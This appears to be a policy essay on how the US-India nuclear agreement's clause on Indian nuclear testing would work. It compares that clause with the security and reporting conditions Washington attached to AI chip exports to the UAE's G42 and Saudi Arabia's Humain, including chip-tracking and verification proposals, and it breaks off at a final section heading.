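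The long list of American sanctions that followed cost India less than might be expected. India already received little American aid. It lost some World Bank loans, but that summer the government raised about $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and the economy grew by about 6 percent in 1998. Japan and Germany suspended aid, while France and Russia declined to impose sanctions. In June, a month after the tests, Russia renewed an old deal to build two reactors at Kudankulam. President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining American sanctions in September 2001.

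### What the texts provide

In July 2005 Prime Minister Singh promised President Bush that India would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. He did not promise to make it permanent or to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement banning all nuclear explosions that has never entered into force. Several other texts are relevant to what would happen if India tested again.

| Text | What it provides if India tests | Who decides |
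|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of July 2005 | Nothing; India only undertakes to continue its moratorium | India |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 123(a)(4) | The United States must have the right to demand the return of what it supplied | The US government |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 129 | American nuclear exports stop | The President, who may let them continue |
| Hyde Act, section 106 | The waivers that made the trade legal lapse | The President |
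| 123 agreement, Article 14 | Testing is not mentioned; either side may end the agreement on a year's notice | Either government |
| NSG waiver | Any member can call for a meeting | The members, by consensus |

Even without section 106, a new Indian test would have stopped American exports under section 129, the older law. Bush waived section 129 for anything India had done before July 18, 2005, and also waived a part of it that would have punished India for continuing its weapons work. These waivers covered the 1998 tests but not any later one.

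The President can waive the cutoff in the Atomic Energy Act, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) notes, but Section 106 of the Hyde Act contains no waiver. The omission looks deliberate, because the U.S. Congress included a waiver elsewhere in the Hyde Act. That clause ends nuclear exports if an Indian company or citizen makes a significant nuclear or missile transfer in breach of international guidelines, unless the President finds that ending them would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or security.

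### How both governments could claim to be right

In August 2007 members of India's parliament demanded an explanation of a State Department spokesman's reported remarks on nuclear testing. In *Statement made by the Minister of External Affairs*, Mukherjee replied that India had "the sovereign right to test and would do so" if the national interest required it. He stressed that the 123 agreement did not mention testing. Singh told parliament much the same on July 22, 2008, the day he survived his confidence vote: "All that we are committed to is a voluntary moratorium."

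The State Department had already told Congress in written answers that if India tested, the United States had the right to end all nuclear cooperation immediately and ask for its supplies back. The answers became public on September 2, 2008, and commentators in India saw a contradiction with Singh's assurance. *Bush administration's answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal* (2008) contrasted that assurance with the American position that cooperation "will" cease at once. But in the passage it quoted, the State Department claimed only a right to end cooperation.

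Both governments were telling the truth on this point, because the agreement preserves India's right to test and lets the United States stop trading with India if it does. The full text, published in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), forbids India to use American supplies in a nuclear explosive but states that it does not affect what either country does with material of its own. An Indian test using Indian plutonium would therefore not break Article 9, the main rule on peaceful use. The United States could still leave the agreement without showing a breach, because either side may leave for any reason.

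The real disagreements were about how fast cooperation could end and what would happen to India's fuel.

Under Article 14, ending the agreement takes a year, but the side that wants to leave can stop cooperating earlier, once it determines that consultations cannot resolve the matter. It makes that determination alone, and no minimum period applies. Indian officials spoke as if the article gave them a year to ease tensions. Anil Kakodkar, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, described a joint body that would have 12 months to decide whether a test justified ending cooperation, but Article 14 contains no such provision.

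The two countries agreed to consider whether a "changed security environment", or similar action by another state, had led to the crisis. This wording fits an Indian test made in response to one by Pakistan or China. Indian diplomats could cite it in Washington, but the United States could consider their argument and still cut off trade.

The State Department's "immediately" was slightly too strong, since the agreement requires prompt consultations first. The difference is small in practice, because American regulators could stop issuing licenses during those consultations. Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008) report in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* that the department also told Congress the agreement was only a framework and did not compel any particular sale.

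### The fuel assurances

India had a bad memory of depending on one supplier. The United States built the Tarapur power station in the 1960s and promised to fuel it, then stopped after India's 1974 test and a change in American law. In 2005 and 2006 Indian negotiators wanted protection against a repeat. Article 5.6 of the 123 agreement contains what they got:

- American support for an Indian reserve of fuel to guard against any disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors
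- help in negotiating a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA
- a promise that, if supplies failed anyway, the two governments would jointly convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.

If these promises applied after a test, the United States would be helping India escape the penalty in U.S. law. Senator Christopher Dodd, who supported the deal, acknowledged the problem at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009). He said few in Congress had liked the President's promise of uninterrupted fuel, because it suggested that the United States might spare India any pain from sanctions.

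The State Department answered that "disruption" meant one that happened through no fault of India's, such as a trade war, a market failure or an American company's failure to deliver. The assurances were not, it wrote, "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". It believed India shared this understanding. That is hard to reconcile with what Mukherjee had told parliament five months before the department wrote its answers, which was that the fuel provisions would keep India's reactors running "in case of cessation of cooperation".

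The text favors India's reading. Article 5.6 does not limit the causes of a disruption, and Article 14 says that its provisions on ending cooperation are not meant to reduce India's rights under Article 5.6. But those rights are weak, because the United States agreed to support a reserve and attend a meeting, and it could do both without selling India any fuel. The agreement sets no size for the reserve, and the two governments had not discussed what Congress meant when it said a reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements".

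Congress tried to settle the matter in October 2008. In the law approving the agreement, it declared that the United States understood the text to mean what the administration had told Congress it meant. It also repeated that if American supplies to India stopped, American policy was to try to stop supplies from other countries. When Bush signed the law, he said it did not change the terms of the agreement. Both governments could therefore keep the interpretation they preferred, much as Warnke and Rabin had in 1968.

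### The fight in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

If only the United States cut off trade, India could still buy from other countries. Before the NSG met in September 2008, Squassoni and her co-authors urged its members to write an automatic end to trade into India's exemption. About 15 governments had proposed conditions of some kind.

By Srivastava's account, the talks in Vienna lasted 76 hours, and by the end of the first day only seven governments were holding out. India then published a statement to win them over. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, said that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". He was repeating India's existing policy in the same words. Because the moratorium was voluntary and unilateral, nobody could enforce it and India owed it to no other government.

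The chief American negotiator in Vienna said the statement had given the talks momentum. In Washington, a reporter asked the State Department's deputy spokesman whether the statement added anything binding or just restated the moratorium. He replied that it referred to a number of commitments and recommended reading it, according to Oneindia's *US hails Mukherjee's statement on nuke test moratorium* (2008).

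By the third day the main dispute was over automatic termination. Austria and Ireland still wanted it, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Bush reportedly called President Hu Jintao. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session, and after three more hours the German chairman announced a consensus.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group members that held out over India's exemption gained very little. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the testing moratorium among several steps India had "voluntarily taken". The members adopted the exemption "based on" those steps, so a government that wanted to stop trade after a test could argue that the basis for the exemption had gone. But the text does not require trade to stop. If any member thinks circumstances call for a meeting, the group holds one and follows paragraph 16 of its guidelines, which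 covers nuclear tests by a buyer and leaves the response to consensus.

Under the consensus rule, any one member could have blocked India's exemption in Vienna. Now that the exemption is in place, the rule favors India, because any one member can prevent its withdrawal.

### A test, step by step

Suppose that India exploded a 20-kiloton device at Pokhran, made with plutonium from its own Dhruva reactor, and announced it the same day.

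The President would first have to determine that a test had taken place. Section 106 sets no deadline or standard of evidence for this, and section 129 also depends on his finding. An Indian announcement would leave him little doubt. If India kept quiet about a much smaller explosion, he could wait for better evidence, as Carter did after the Vela satellite's double flash.

Once the President made his finding, the waivers would lapse. American law would again require safeguards on all of India's nuclear material before any export of reactors, fuel or major parts, and India could not meet that requirement without opening its weapons plants to inspectors. Section 129 would also block these exports because of the test itself. The Glenn amendment would separately end aid, arms sales and government credit. The 123 agreement would remain in force until one side ended it, though little trade could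 take place under it.

A president who wanted to keep selling could use his power under section 129 by determining that a cutoff would seriously damage nonproliferation or American security. Congress would then have 60 days of session to vote to stop him. Section 106 would still apply, and he could not exempt the 123 agreement a second time, because Congress let that authority expire on October 8, 2008. The Atomic Energy Act has other overrides for individual exports, also subject to a vote in Congress, but he would need a new law to restore normal trade.

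President Carter used such an override in 1980, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license a shipment of fuel for Tarapur because India did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The House voted to block him, but the Senate allowed the shipment by two votes.

The next step would be to take back what the United States had sold. Under Article 14 it would have to:

1. tell India which items it wanted, on or before the day the agreement ended
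2. consult India again, giving "special consideration" to keeping India's reactors running
3. agree with India on the quantities, the method and the price
4. make sure that the removal was safe
5. pay the fair market value of the items and the costs of removing them.

Dodd asked whether this met the Atomic Energy Act's demand for a right to "require" the return of supplies. The State Department insisted that it did. The right exists on paper, but a buyer that has to agree on the compensation can drag out the talks. Physically returning the supplies is a bigger obstacle. Fresh fuel can go back in the container it came in, but nobody is going to dismantle a power reactor that has run for ten years and ship its radioactive parts across an ocean. For now the question is mostly theoretical, since India has no American power reactor supplied under the agreement.

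Inspections would continue even if the American agreement ended. Article 16 keeps its safeguards provisions in force for as long as any supplied items remain in India, and the IAEA's agreement with India does not depend on the American one. India might claim a right to "corrective measures" if its fuel ran short, but it would have a weak case for removing reactors from inspection.

### Would Russia and France follow?

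Neither would have to, because American law does not bind them and either could block a collective cutoff in the NSG. Members are supposed to avoid undercutting any joint response while the group consults, though.

Judging by its record, Russia would continue nuclear cooperation with India after another test. It renewed the Kudankulam reactor deal within weeks of India's 1998 tests, and Indian newspapers reported in 2009 that a new agreement with Moscow guaranteed fuel even if cooperation ended. In 2023 Russia also withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty.

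France is harder to predict. It had ratified the treaty only a month before India's 1998 tests, yet it refused to join sanctions. It had also taken over as Tarapur's fuel supplier in the early 1980s, with American consent, after the United States stopped fueling the plant. Congress may have been thinking of that episode when it wrote in the Hyde Act that the United States should not encourage other countries to continue exports that its own laws had ended.

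Japan would probably end nuclear cooperation with India if India tested again. When the two countries signed a nuclear agreement in 2016, Japan insisted on a separate note recording its view that it could end cooperation if India abandoned the September 2008 statement. India signed the note, then described it as a record of Japanese opinion.

### No test since May 1998

India has kept its moratorium for more than 28 years, and outsiders have good reason to believe it. The test ban treaty's organization in Vienna runs about 300 stations that detect radioactive gas and explosions underground, underwater and in the air. India hosts none of them because it has not signed the treaty, but the network can detect small tests from far away. In 2006 it picked up North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

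India could in theory break its promise unnoticed by conducting very small tests. It said that two of its 1998 devices exploded on May 13 with a combined yield of under a kiloton, but outside seismologists found no signal from them. Either the explosions were weaker than India claimed or the desert sand muffled them. American law counts a device as a nuclear explosive if it can release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, which is below what instruments can reliably detect. Tests too small to detect would help somewhat with safety and basic physics, but they could not prove that a hydrogen bomb works at full power.

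Satellites sometimes give warning of a test too. In 1995 American intelligence spotted preparations at Pokhran, and India did not test after Washington protested. Three years later Indian engineers hid their work better, and the tests surprised the CIA.

India still describes the policy in the words it used in 2008. On October 19, 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament representing India at the United Nations, said that India "remains committed to its voluntary unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment* (2026) reports that in the same speech Tewari offered to turn two other Indian policies, not using nuclear weapons first and not using them against countries that have none, into binding international agreements, but he made no such offer about testing.

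### Reasons India might want to test

India announced in 1998 that one of its devices was a hydrogen bomb with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Outside seismologists doubted this from the start because they estimated the combined yield of all the May 11 explosions at roughly 10 to 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb uses a small fission explosion to set off a larger fusion explosion, so if the fusion stage failed, most of the expected energy would be missing.

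In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the Defense Ministry's part of the tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its design and that India needed to test again. He pointed out that the device had left its shaft largely undamaged, although a 45-kiloton explosion should have blown out a large crater. Kakodkar and his predecessor, Rajagopala Chidambaram, answered that the rock around the shaft explained the missing crater and that radioactive samples confirmed the yield. They said India had enough data to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons without another test, and the government sided with them.

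Outsiders can't settle this because India has not released the sample data. Santhanam's claim deserves weight because he knew the program and gained nothing obvious by making it. Kakodkar and Chidambaram knew more about the device, but they were defending their own institution's work. If Santhanam was right, India relies mainly on fission weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, perhaps boosted with some fusion fuel.

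Pressure to test came from a different source on October 30, 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also said on television that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing. India's foreign ministry responded by criticizing Pakistan's history of secret nuclear activity, but announced no change in India's own policy. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still urging nuclear-armed countries to maintain their moratoriums, according to Kashmir Life's *Guterres Urges Nuclear-Armed States to Maintain Testing Moratorium, Back Global Ban*.

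Srivastava wrote in 2008 that India wanted room to respond if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing. If India tested in response to an American test, Article 14 would oblige Washington to take its own test into account before penalizing India. Section 106 has no such provision, so the president would have to cut off India's nuclear trade or avoid finding that India had tested.

### What India would lose

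The American clause can end only American trade, and there has been very little of it. In September 2008, the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Remarks to the media by MEA Official Spokesperson* (2008) announced India's plans to buy, but two years later India's parliament passed a liability law that deterred the sellers.

Most countries make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident and protect the plant's suppliers from claims. India's 2010 law also made the operator pay, but let it recover money from a supplier if defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Other Indian laws might have exposed suppliers to further claims. Legislators had in mind the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Many Indians thought the plant's owner had paid far too little for it.

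American manufacturers are private companies and would not accept that risk. In 2016 President Obama and Prime Minister Modi announced preparations for six Westinghouse reactors, with contracts due by June 2017, but Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. France has spent well over a decade negotiating to build six reactors at Jaitapur. Russia's state-owned reactor builder, Rosatom, started work on four more reactors at Kudankulam under the same liability law.

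In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act. Sahdev and Das (2026), in *India opened the reactor, not the fuel*, explain that the act lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear plants for the first time, while the government keeps enrichment, reprocessing and uranium mining for itself. The act also dealt with the main American complaint by removing the special right to pursue suppliers over defective equipment, though a contract can still include one.

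New business has been slow to follow. The government told parliament in July 2026 that it had granted no private licenses because it was still writing the rules, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). In August, World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported that a draft was out for comment. The draft would require operators to hold insurance, other financial security or a mixture of the two, according to Jacob's *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards* (2026). The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) reported that American companies were preparing a long response to the draft, which suggests they were interested but still some way from starting construction.

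Russia kept its lead. In September 2026 Rosatom offered India small reactors and large ones of a newer type, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia’s Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India’s 100 GW nuclear goal* (2026). On November 30 Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told reporters that the two sides had prepared an agreement on a new site, and that he hoped India would give its final approval and they would then sign. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* (2026) nevertheless announces a deal. India is also adding reactors of its own design. World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (2026) reported the start of site studies for two 700-megawatt units at Kakrapar.

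Imported uranium is the more valuable part of the trade. India has bought it from Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada and Uzbekistan, among others, and may use it only in inspected reactors. The eight older heavy-water reactors that India does not open to inspectors account for about 2,400 of its roughly 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Up to about 6,400 megawatts, or nearly three-quarters, could therefore run on imported fuel.

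A cutoff of foreign nuclear fuel would do limited damage, because nuclear power supplies only about 3 percent of India's electricity. Even if every foreign supplier stopped at once and India had no reserves, it would lose a little over 2 percent of its electricity. The real loss would be smaller. Canada might well stop deliveries, as it did after the 1974 test, but Russia would probably continue, and India could send some of its own uranium to the affected reactors.

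### Did the clause keep India from testing?

The termination clause can't have caused the first years of India's restraint. India went more than seven years without a test before the joint statement of 2005, and ten before the 123 agreement entered into force. Dodd reminded the Senate that India and the United States had already pledged in 2000 to continue their moratoriums. In 2005 India promised to continue a moratorium it was already observing and had given no sign of wanting to end.

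The sanctions of 1998 could explain the early years better, since the Glenn amendment would have applied again to any new test. But they had hurt India only briefly, and Congress had begun to soften them within months. An Indian leader would have learned from this that India could withstand the sanctions for a test, but might also have noticed that its economy was becoming more open to foreign trade and investment every year, so the next round could do more harm.

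A lack of military need seems to me a stronger explanation than either, if Kakodkar and Chidambaram were right about the data. Even if they were wrong, a fission bomb can destroy the center of a city, and India's stated aim is to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. More powerful and lighter warheads would be useful on missiles that carry several, but they aren't essential to that aim.

India also has a strategic reason to want other countries to refrain from testing. It has tested six devices, counting the one in 1974, while China has carried out 45 tests. If an Indian test led China to resume testing, China's weapons designers would be building on far more experience. Pakistan would almost certainly respond with its own tests, as it did in May 1998.

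The best argument that the clause deterred testing comes from the dispute of 2009, when a well-placed insider said publicly that India's most powerful weapon did not work. The NSG exemption was barely a year old, and India was so short of uranium that its power stations had recently been running at about half their capacity. The first imports were only starting to arrive, and a test would have put them at risk. It may be a coincidence that the government accepted the more reassuring account of the 1998 yield, but it had a good reason to prefer that account. However, the fuel at risk came from France, Russia and Kazakhstan, and section 106 did not cover it, so the American clause mattered only to the extent that other suppliers might have followed Washington's lead.

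So the clause was probably at most a minor reason India has kept its moratorium. Indian leaders already had several other reasons not to test, and there is no public record of any of them deciding against a test because of the clause.

The termination clause could matter more if India expands its nuclear power as planned. The government wants 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times what it has now, and it will struggle to get there without foreign reactors and fuel. If American companies build some of those reactors, a cutoff could leave India without parts and fuel for plants that cost billions of dollars. But the companies would also have contracts to lose, and they would lobby the President and Congress to protect them, which would make it harder for Washington to use the clause.

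## Conditions on countries that seek advanced AI

Washington had little leverage over India partly because India could buy reactors and uranium from other countries. It has more leverage over buyers of AI chips, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Developers train and run advanced AI in large data centers with thousands of these chips. Since 2025 the United States has let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy the chips on conditions. The main buyer in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the main buyer in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

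### What the Gulf buyers accepted

G42's data centers had used servers from Huawei, a Chinese company on an American blacklist. G42 made its first concession in December 2023, when its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out these purchases (Fortune, 2023). In March 2025 the UAE also pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which helped its case for chips (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States was "no longer the only game in town" and had to win partners before China did.

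Trump signed AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. The first export licenses for the UAE covered only American companies operating there, such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The US Commerce Department approved exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain on November 19 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements when it announced the approvals.

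It has not published them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors the sales, called the wording a "vague mandate" and urged the department to spell it out. The institute also noted that 35,000 chips is a modest number. A one-gigawatt data center needs about 500,000, so each company could fill about 7 percent of one.

Most of the public detail about security comes from G42, the buyer. It describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with guarded buildings, screened staff, constant logging and separation between groups of users, modeled on American cybersecurity standards. A G42 press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says this system was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. In February 2026 the company announced that it would also verify each chip's location and use cryptography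 to track what its chips were doing. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes this monitoring as already built, but G42's announcement mentions only an "intent to develop and implement" it.

The terms changed again on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows G42, its subsidiary Core42, eight American companies and the Emirati government, including its armed forces, to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. But the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again. The rule does not define a U.S. company. According to The Next Web, G42's executives have held exploratory talks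 about selling a majority stake to American firms.

| Demand | What is public | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data centers | G42's outline of its own controls | BIS | No specific penalty published |
| Reports to Washington | Only that they are required | BIS | No specific penalty published |
| No diversion to China | General export law | BIS, which keeps an export control officer in the UAE | Fines, prosecution or loss of access |
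| Limits on Chinese customers | A rule of November 2026 | The data center first, then BIS | The same |
| Investment in the United States | The $1.4 trillion pledge | No checker named | None stated |
| G42 to become American | The deadline in the July rule | The Commerce Department | G42 must reapply |

G42 has also promised to match what it builds in the UAE with building in the United States, according to Inc. Arabia.

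Humain did not get the July exemption, so it still needs licenses, but it is expanding. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips, more than the 2025 approval covered.

India has no comparable bargain. In 2018, after India had joined three of the four main export control regimes, the Commerce Department put it in a favored group of countries, which does not include Israel. Indian companies can therefore generally buy advanced chips without the kind of license to which Washington attached the Gulf conditions. The UAE entered the group in 2026, the only country to do so without joining any of the regimes, as Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and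 military equipment*.

### How the terms hold up

The Gulf terms do badly on the first of the four questions asked about the nuclear promises, which is whether the condition was defined. Readers can compare the dates and reactors in India's separation plan with what India did. Nobody outside the two governments and the companies can make the same comparison for G42, because the security requirements are secret. The clearest condition is the April 2027 deadline, but it also depends on an undefined phrase.

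BIS can notice a breach more easily than the public can, but the July rule gives it fewer occasions to check for one. Each license application used to make officials consider who would use the chips. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year, which it calculates will save $950 in paperwork. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have the opportunity to argue over companies like G42, whose licenses had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. Exporters must still keep records, and the general bans on dangerous users and uses still apply.

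The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and rule on a new applicant. Congress has no vote. Critics doubt that this administration would judge the UAE strictly. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that UAE-linked investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the timing does not prove that the money bought the decisions. But an official who found G42 in breach would be ruling against a business partner of the President's family.

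The penalties are heavy on paper. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale. BIS could also cut G42 off from American technology, which would ruin its plans. But punishing G42 would also hurt the United States, a choice similar to the one Carter faced over Israel in 1979. American companies are building data centers in the UAE, and the July rule praises the UAE's help in the 2026 war with Iran.

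BIS has published no finding on whether G42 or Humain met the requirements, and no confirmed case of either company diverting chips is public. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States got for relaxing its controls. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and that his company argues the change will strengthen AI security.

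Washington has also made the purpose of its main condition less clear. It demanded that Gulf buyers keep American chips away from China, but in November 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The condition still lets Washington choose which Chinese companies get which chips, but that is a weaker aim than keeping the technology out of China, and it is harder to ask others to make sacrifices for it.

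### Is there an AI equivalent of a nuclear test?

The construction of a very large data center is the part of AI development most visible from outside, though it is less visible than a nuclear test. A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and its cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite images, so it is hard to hide. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, as Soliman (2026) recounts in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*.

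A nuclear explosion shows that a country has a working device, while a data center, which is legal and ordinary, shows only that its owner could train a powerful model. The AI equivalent of the explosion would be the moment when a model first learned to do something dangerous, such as designing a pathogen. That moment has no outward sign, and the developer may not notice it until testers try the model weeks later.

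Other countries can see a published model, but publication is voluntary. A government could train a powerful model and use it secretly in its intelligence service. This would require only discreet staff, whereas Israel needed decades of American silence to keep its arsenal officially unconfirmed. A large cyberattack might reveal that someone had such a model, but investigators would then have to work out whose it was, a question still unresolved for the 1979 flash.

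### Civilian and military computing

India could divide its reactors into civilian and military lists because each reactor stays where it is and makes plutonium at a known rate. AI chips are harder to divide this way because the same chip can be used to design a drug and select bombing targets on the same day, and the only on-site record of what it was used for is in logs that the operator controls.

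The July rule sorts buyers by who they are and does not try to separate civilian from military use. The UAE's armed forces can get chips on the same terms as its civilian ministries. This is reasonable if Washington's only worry is China, but it would not work for an agreement to limit military AI, because inspectors would need to know what each data center was computing.

Even perfect monitoring would not solve the problem that critics raised about India's uranium. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips that nobody inspects, all used for hospital records and weather forecasts. It buys 35,000 more and promises to use them only for civilian work. It can then move the hospital and weather work to the new chips and use the original 10,000 for its army without breaking its promise.

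### Counting chips and finding them

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, so some always sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. A chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, and very few factories can make the best ones.

An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose G42 had received 35,000 chips and sent 1,000 of them to China, and the inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 34 in 35 chance of being in place, so the chance that all 100 are is less than 6 percent. The inspector could therefore probably discover the transfer in an afternoon, given an honest list of the chips delivered and a way to tell a real chip from a relabeled one.

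A chip's location can also be checked from a distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes that a trusted server send a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, allowing for the round trip. The nearest point in China is more than 2,300 kilometers away. The test fails if a thief can copy the secret key inside the chip. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because a congested network can also delay it.

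A buyer in China, however, has little need to move the chip. It can rent time on a machine in the Gulf over the internet, and every location check will show the chip where it should be. BIS tried to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, among other countries. Since the July exemption does not override limits on end use, this new limit probably binds G42 as well.

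Enforcing it requires knowing who the customer is, but a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a friendly broker. The same rule added license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Meanwhile, House Democrats suspected that officials had mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore and were demanding its records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

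### What a supplier can still do after delivery

A delivered chip keeps working whatever its owner does. The July rule gives no right to demand the chips back, whereas the American agreement with India includes a right of return, at least on paper. The supplier's leverage is that it can refuse the next sale. The Middle East Institute notes that chips have a short period at peak performance before a new generation replaces them. A buyer that wants to stay close to the leading edge must therefore buy again every few years, so in this respect chips are more like reactor fuel than reactors.

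G42's deadline is well designed because the approval lapses unless BIS extends it, so doubt or delay in Washington works against the company. Congress wrote the Pressler amendment on Pakistan the same way, whereas the termination clause for India requires a president's finding. However, BIS can extend G42's approval with a simple notice and does not have to certify anything about the company's conduct.

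Leverage over a finished model is far weaker. A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. The owner still has the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A chip supplier can't prevent the copying but keeps some influence over how widely a stolen model is used, because the thief needs chips to run it and a great many to serve millions of users.

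### Proposals for verifying limits

Several researchers have designed ways to check promises that no government has yet made, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites, informants and electricity records need almost none, inspections need the host's consent, and reporting by the chips themselves needs rules about how companies build them. The paper lists ways to evade each method, so a workable system would have to combine several.

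The most detailed technical scheme is probably Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to check that it really produces those weights.
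3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large number outside the system.

The developer would not have to make its data or model public. The scheme depends on a method for proving how a model was trained, which researchers had not perfected when Shavit wrote. The scheme does not apply to consumer devices, and it can't read fingerprints from chips sold without the software. Training on those chips would have to be detected in some other way, as would activity at the Indian reactors not listed for inspection.

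A third approach would limit what the hardware can do instead of monitoring it. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a digital license, and chips that can connect only to a fixed group of others, too few for a large training run. Renewable licenses would give a supplier the leverage after delivery that it now lacks. They would also mean that Washington, or a hacker, could shut down chips used by another country's hospitals and banks. India's experience of losing its fuel for Tarapur suggests that buyers would resent that risk.

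G42's plan for location checks and cryptographic tracking is the closest thing to a trial of these ideas. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said it could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The plan would provide useful evidence about what verification can do if it works and if someone other than G42 reads the results, but neither is established yet.

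### The argument over the nuclear comparison

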